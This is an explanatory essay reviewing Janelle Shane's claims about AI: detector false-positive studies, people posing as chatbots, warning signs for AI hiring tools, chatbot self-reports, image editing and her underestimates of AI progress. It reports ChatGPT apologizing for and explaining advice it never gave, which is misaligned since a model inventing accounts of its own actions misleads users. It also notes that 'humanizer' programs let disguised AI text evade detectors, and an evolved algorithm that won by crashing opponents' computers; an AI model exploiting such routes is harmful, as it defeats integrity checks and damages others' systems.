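The best detectors have improved a lot since Shane's post. A good way to measure their false positive rate is to test them on writing from before ChatGPT. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, novels and résumés. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022.

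| Study | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram (commercial) | Under 1% in every genre |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero and Originality.ai (commercial) | 0–2.4%, depending on genre |
| Jabarian and Imas | RoBERTa (open-source, trained on GPT-2 text) | 31–78%, depending on genre |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% of 306 abstracts |
| Park and colleagues | Binoculars (public research tool) | 0.0% |
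| Park and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT (public research tool) | 25% |
| Park and colleagues | RoBERTa | 93% |
| Park and colleagues | Log-rank (a simple predictability score) | 100% |

Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's cutoff to their own test passages, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but the choice of detector still matters more than anything else in the table. A teacher who checks an essay with the wrong one may get worse results than the detectors in the Stanford study did.

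The bias against non-native writers is no longer universal either. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. It flagged virtually no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, but at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants in the 2025 cycle. Its false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector tested on Czech text, and the detectors worked well without relying on perplexity. Non-native writers produced less predictable Czech than native writers, because grammatical errors are surprising in a heavily inflected language.

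General-purpose language models have caught up with the specialist tools. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written. Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts. By the same rule of thumb, Pangram's result puts its true rate of false alarms below about 3 in 10,000. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero in a smaller test of 200 human and 200 machine texts. Granta, which published the prizewinning story, was ridiculed for asking Claude whether AI had written it, but Desai and colleagues say the magazine was just a few months early.

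Shane's factual case against detectors is out of date for the best of them. Her advice holds up better, because a detector can correctly identify a model's wording and still lead to an unfair accusation. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of abstracts that people had written, and two commercial detectors then flagged between 38 and 80 percent of them, depending on the detector and the period. The model had supplied some of the words, but the research and the argument were still the work of people. When the researchers ran machine-edited and machine-written abstracts through a "humanizer," a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent. Shane's conclusion therefore needs revising. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI now runs a greater risk of being accused than one who doesn't use it, but a student who cheats and disguises the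 text may still run the lowest risk.

Newer models can make part of this distinction. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99 percent of the texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose. But *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that judging a text does not certify that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. If an exam allows no help, the examiner needs to know what happened while the student was writing.

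Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before punishing anyone suspected of using AI. In *Proving Humanity*, Gaviola describes a UC Davis student whom several detectors wrongly incriminated in 2023. He got the accusation dropped after providing his document history. She also notes that such records can mislead, because someone can read a chatbot's answer in one window and type it into another. A revision history is good evidence for an innocent writer who kept one, but a missing history doesn't prove that the writer used AI.

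### Imitating AI after ChatGPT

In early 2024, the creators of a stand-up special claimed that an AI had learned to imitate the late comedian George Carlin from his work. After his estate threatened to sue, one of them admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. Patti's claim had been implausible to anyone who knew what neural networks produced in 2018. By 2024, coherence no longer showed that a person had written a comedy routine, and it took a legal threat to get the creators to say how they had made theirs.

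Other people pretend to be AI openly. On the website Your AI Slop Bores Me, visitors submit requests as they would to a chatbot, and other visitors answer them. They can choose to be "human" or to "larp as ai" (live-action role-play), and anyone playing the AI has 75 seconds to reply, so the drawings are hasty. Its creator, Mihir Maroju, a 17-year-old in India, told NPR in 2026 that the site had attracted more than 25 million unique visitors in about a month (*Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots*). Maroju's players imitate the service a chatbot provides, with instant answers to any request, whereas Patti imitated the way bots wrote.

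The comedian Ben Palmer set up fake ChatGPT sites with addresses similar to the real one and answered the messages himself, without telling visitors that a person was replying. One user in China, where the real ChatGPT is unavailable, asked for an article on climate change and refused to believe that the site was a joke. Palmer eventually had the real ChatGPT write the article and passed it on.

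## Judging claims about what an AI can do

A buyer who knows that a product really is a machine learning algorithm still has to find out whether it does what the seller says. Shane's book gives four warning signs and applies them to a start-up that offers to screen job candidates, using software that analyzes short video interviews and picks out the likely top performers. Employers would like such a product because interviewing dozens of people for one job takes a lot of time, and software doesn't get tired or hold grudges.

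### The four warning signs

Shane's first warning sign is that the problem is too hard. People already struggle to tell whether a job candidate is excited or just a good actor, and to allow for disability and cultural differences. A program would also have to handle jokes and tone of voice. If a candidate mentioned this week's news, a program trained on last year's interviews might mark the answer down as nonsense.

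A company may also train its program to solve a different problem from the one it intends. The start-up wants to find the best candidates, but its training data records only which candidates hiring managers liked in the past, so the program learns to find similar people. Shane notes that, all else being equal, résumés with names that sound white and male are more likely to lead to interviews, and that managers who are women or members of minorities tend to share this preference. A program that reproduced those decisions perfectly would meet its training goal and repeat their bias.

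The third sign is that the program can take a shortcut. Shane's example is a Stanford project in which researchers trained a program to distinguish pictures of skin cancer from those of healthy skin. They discovered that they had built a "ruler detector," because many of the tumors in the training data had been photographed next to a ruler. SmartBrief's *Giraffes and Rulers and Onesies, Oh My!*, an interview with Shane, explains that dermatologists like to measure the spots that worry them. The ruler was therefore a sign that a doctor was already suspicious, and it wouldn't help the program classify a photo of a mole taken at home.

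"Ruler detector" is probably too strong a name, since a program can use both rulers and the skin itself to identify cancer. But a high score on similar photographs wouldn't show how much it relied on each. To find out, the researchers could crop out the rulers and test the program on the same lesions again.

The hiring program's shortcut might be to prefer white men. It might also be something nobody would think of. For example, if the company had filmed all its successful candidates with one camera, the program could learn to recognize that camera from the data stored with each video.

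Deleting sensitive information, such as race or sex, doesn't prevent bias. Shane told Gizmodo in 2019 that when a company says its algorithm can't be racially biased because it wasn't given information about race, "that's the first sign that you have to worry." A program can often infer race from a ZIP code or a college. In the Penumbric interview, she described a résumé program that Amazon abandoned because the program kept discriminating against women. Even when it wasn't given a candidate's sex, it picked up on extracurricular activities and subtle differences in word choice.

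The last sign is flawed data, and Shane says the other three are most often evidence of it. The signs overlap, since a biased record of past hiring gives the program both the wrong goal and a convenient shortcut. The signs work better as questions for the seller than as a score out of four. A buyer can ask whose decisions the program learned to imitate, and what else the successful examples had in common.

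### Published figures and irrelevant changes

Shane thinks careful work might produce a hiring program that is measurably less biased than human managers. But without "published stats to prove it," she writes, "we can be pretty sure that bias is still there." She told Penumbric that a company can get such figures by running the program on résumés from candidates of different backgrounds and looking for trends that shouldn't be there.

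She also recommends testing programs a little outside their usual conditions. Her favorite example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to handle a Rubik's Cube. In one test, the hand didn't drop the cube when a plush giraffe was pushed against it. Shane has since campaigned, not very seriously, for a "plush giraffe perturbation test" in every AI paper.

A tester can check a program that scores job interviews by changing something that has nothing to do with the job. SmartBrief mentions a program that gave applicants higher scores if they had a bookcase behind them. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, and found that adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video changed the applicant's personality scores.

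HireVue, a leading seller of video interviews, has since given up part of what worried Shane. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces, though it continued to score their words. It said the visual analysis no longer added much to its analysis of the words.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent audit for bias by sex and race. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and employers have a lot of freedom to decide that theirs aren't covered. But applicants in New York usually can't look up the figures Shane wanted. The required audits also leave out disability, one of her main concerns.

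### The secret squirrel

Asking a chatbot about itself is no substitute for testing it. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he published an interview in which its answers described feelings. Shane replied with *Interview with a squirrel* on her blog, AI Weirdness. She wrote an introduction saying that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was secretly a squirrel, and then asked it questions as a reporter. According to GPT-3's answers, which she left unedited, being a squirrel was "very exciting" and involved a lot of running, jumping and food, and anyone who doubted it should "come and see for themselves."

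In other interviews, GPT-3 answered as a tyrannosaurus, a former vacuum cleaner pilot and a Magic 8 Ball. As the Magic 8 Ball, it wrote that it was "quite comfortable in here," and as the Chicago River, that it enjoyed the green dye on St. Patrick's Day.

Her argument has four steps:

1. The interview is supposed to show that LaMDA is conscious because LaMDA can describe being conscious.
2. GPT-3 can describe being a squirrel just as readily.
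3. GPT-3 is not a squirrel.
4. A language model can therefore describe an inner life that it doesn't have, so the description alone is no reason to believe in one.

The argument works because a statement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to be made when the claim is true than when it is false. If a model's descriptions of itself match whatever the prompt suggests, they aren't evidence of what it is.

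Shane points out that the interviews with supposedly conscious AIs used leading questions, as hers did. Early in his interview, for example, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. Shane adds that GPT-3's training data would have included many examples of how people online expect a conscious AI to behave. The training data matters more when a model claims to be conscious without such an obvious hint, because it may still be imitating examples like these.

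The squirrel interview doesn't show that language models lack consciousness. A human actor could give the same interview, and nobody would conclude that the actor has no feelings. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious doesn't settle the matter either, because developers can train it to say that as well. Shane's own claim was modest. She told Scientific American that she had wanted to "poke holes in the argument" that a program which can describe being a sentient AI must be one.

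### Apologies for things that never happened

People also ask chatbots to explain their mistakes. In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* (2025), Shane complained that even journalists treat the answers as if they meant something. In a new conversation with no history, she got ChatGPT to apologize for advice it had never given her about hiring a giraffe. It also apologized for telling her to trade a cow for three beans, and suggested that she start a blog called "The Cow-for-Beans Chronicles." When it apologized for setting dinosaurs loose in Central Park, it listed the steps it was supposedly already taking to deal with them.

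Shane's least silly example is her most useful. ChatGPT apologized for telling her to plant radishes too late in the season, though it had never given her that advice. It explained that it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised more specific advice about radishes in the future. A gardener would have found this explanation believable.

Shane concluded that any apology or self-reflection from a chatbot is "meaningless." Her experiments clearly show that an apology isn't evidence that the chatbot did what it's apologizing for. But she also claims more broadly that a chatbot's explanations don't describe what it did and that its promises change nothing.

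The claim about promises is now only partly true. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations if the user allows it. A complaint about radishes may therefore affect the advice that user gets next time, but it won't change the underlying model or the advice other gardeners get. Even without memory, a chatbot can reread the current conversation, so it may correctly identify an earlier mistake.

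The claim about explanations is harder to test, because someone has to find out what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal connections estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Shane would expect this, because it is the explanation a person would probably write.

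But later that year Lindsey found some exceptions, which he described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept inside a model, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It could not have got the answer from the conversation, because the concept didn't appear there.

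Another of his experiments resembles Shane's. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on that earlier activity, not only on the text.

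"Meaningless" is therefore too strong, at least for some newer models, but a method that works one time in five is too unreliable to justify trusting an explanation. A user who wants to know why a chatbot gave bad advice will still learn more by changing the question slightly and comparing the answers than by asking the chatbot to explain itself.

### Asking for a small change

In *an exercise in frustration* (AI Weirdness, 2024), Shane tested another common claim, that image generators can replace artists. She had read an anonymous Facebook post about a studio art director who hired people to make art with AI. They could produce pictures, but when the director asked for a minor revision, they sent back completely different ones.

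To see whether this was plausible, Shane asked ChatGPT, which used the image generator DALL-E 3, for a closed box with a tyrannosaurus hidden inside. The box had some unidentifiable symbols on it. She selected them and asked for a tyrannosaurus silhouette and the word "DANGER" instead. The first dinosaur had a skinny neck, and the next had a huge, clublike jaw. When she asked for the dinosaur to face the word, it appeared on top of the word, and one revision later it was melting into a blob. She then asked for the same box, only larger. The new picture had a much better dinosaur, but the box was different, was in a slightly different room, and was labeled "Tyrannosauris."

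Shane had similar trouble with an image of a giraffe on a baking show. The more she asked for a single deep pie, the more flat ones she got. When she asked for the same picture with rain outside the tent, she got a new picture of a clear, starry night. She concluded that each revision either started the image over or made it worse.

The restarts happened because, for a change to the whole picture, ChatGPT wrote a new description and DALL-E 3 drew a new image from it, so nothing ensured that the new image would keep the old box. Newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, both from 2025, can work from the existing picture and are designed for this kind of editing.

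*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) gives some idea of how quickly image generators improved. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed to produce 11 of the requested pictures in three tries each. By July 2025, GPT-4o failed on only four of those 11. It drew a rabbit with four ears on the first try, and a rabbit with human ears after one correction. The experiments tested drawing odd things and responding to corrections, but not leaving the rest of a picture unchanged, so they don't directly repeat Shane's experiment. Still, her conclusion that every revision fails was about one system in 2024, and buyers shouldn't apply it to current ones.

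Her test itself is still a good one. A seller can choose the best of many pictures for a demonstration, whereas a client who asks for one small change sees how the system copes with someone else's wishes. The same test would suit a program that writes reports or software. (Shane also objected that image generators compete with the artists whose work they were trained on without permission. Better editing does nothing to answer that.)

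### Skepticism can mislead too

Shane's advice mostly protects people from overestimating AI, but some of her own forecasts encouraged them to underestimate it. In her 2019 book, she wrote that stories about AIs killing all humans depend on machines that can reason critically and understand the world much as people do, which she did not expect "for the foreseeable future." She cited the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. According to *artificial stupidity*, a review of the book in Physics World, her view was that most of AI's problems arise because algorithms are about as bright as an earthworm.

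She gave her reasons to Penumbric a year later. People compare the number of artificial neurons with the number in a brain, but each real neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one. People are also bad at judging which tasks are hard. They were astonished when computers mastered chess and assumed that answering the phone would be easy, yet computers were still bad at answering phones despite the money to be made. She expected "real simple AI for the foreseeable future," with anything humanlike many decades or even centuries away.

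By late 2026 AI could do far more than this suggests. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement. It still failed on more than half, but these are varied jobs done to a client's standard, very different from the narrow, well-defined problems that Shane thought suited AI best.

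AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December an Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

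None of this proves that the programs understand the world as people do, and Shane never said what would. But she treated humanlike understanding as necessary for a program to be broadly capable or seriously dangerous. Either she was wrong about broad capability, or the programs now have enough understanding for it.

A story in her own book gave reason to doubt the second half even in 2019. In 1997 some programmers had their algorithms play tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. One algorithm, which had evolved its own strategy, began winning every game by placing its moves extremely far away. Its opponents' computers ran out of memory trying to represent the enormous board, and crashed. The algorithm didn't need to understand computers or intend harm. A much more capable program might do real damage in the same way, without deciding to rebel. Ng's comparison also depended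 on the danger being very far off, which is much harder to assume after the past year's progress.

Shane's way of working may have contributed to the mistake. She told Scientific American that she has always focused on the differences between AI text and human writing, because that is where the interesting results are. A collection of failures is good evidence of what programs get wrong at the time, but it can't show which failures will last. The warning sign "the problem is too hard" has the same weakness, because a judgment of difficulty may be out of date within a year. Her warnings about shortcuts and wrongly chosen goals also apply to stronger programs, since a cleverer program may find more shortcuts.

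Her rule for generative AI needs a similar correction. In the same interview she said it was not a good choice for anything "where having the correct answer would be important," because its training rewards sounding correct. She had earlier found that a text generator would confidently give a horse three eyes, "two in front and one in back." But developers now also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and this rewards being correct. AI is useful for mathematical proofs, where a correct answer is all that matters, because mistakes can be caught. Shane's own example of a success, drug discovery, also works because researchers test the program's suggestions in a laboratory. A safer rule would be that nobody should rely on an important answer they cannot check.

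She had not revised her view much by the time of that interview, which appeared in a 2025 special edition. She agreed that the technology had "grown and changed," but still saw the same kinds of mistakes in it. She admitted that people had surprised her, because she hadn't predicted that anyone would sell AI-generated mushroom guides with dangerous advice, or that there would be a market for text that was "not really correct."

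Her posts from the fall of 2026 don't return to the forecasts. In *Giddy up, it's Botober 2026* (Shane, 2026), she tried to get drawing prompts from Gemma 3, a Google language model, and gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She went back to char-rnn, a tiny neural network from 2015, and trained it on her laptop with the names of 42,000 racehorses. It produced "Lady Attackpot" and "Speed Puddin." Most of her other posts that season were about optics, including *Laser Light Cannon* (Shane, 2026), which reviews a cartoon laser, and *Fluorescent Thanksgiving* (Shane, 2026), which has photographs of glowing cranberries.
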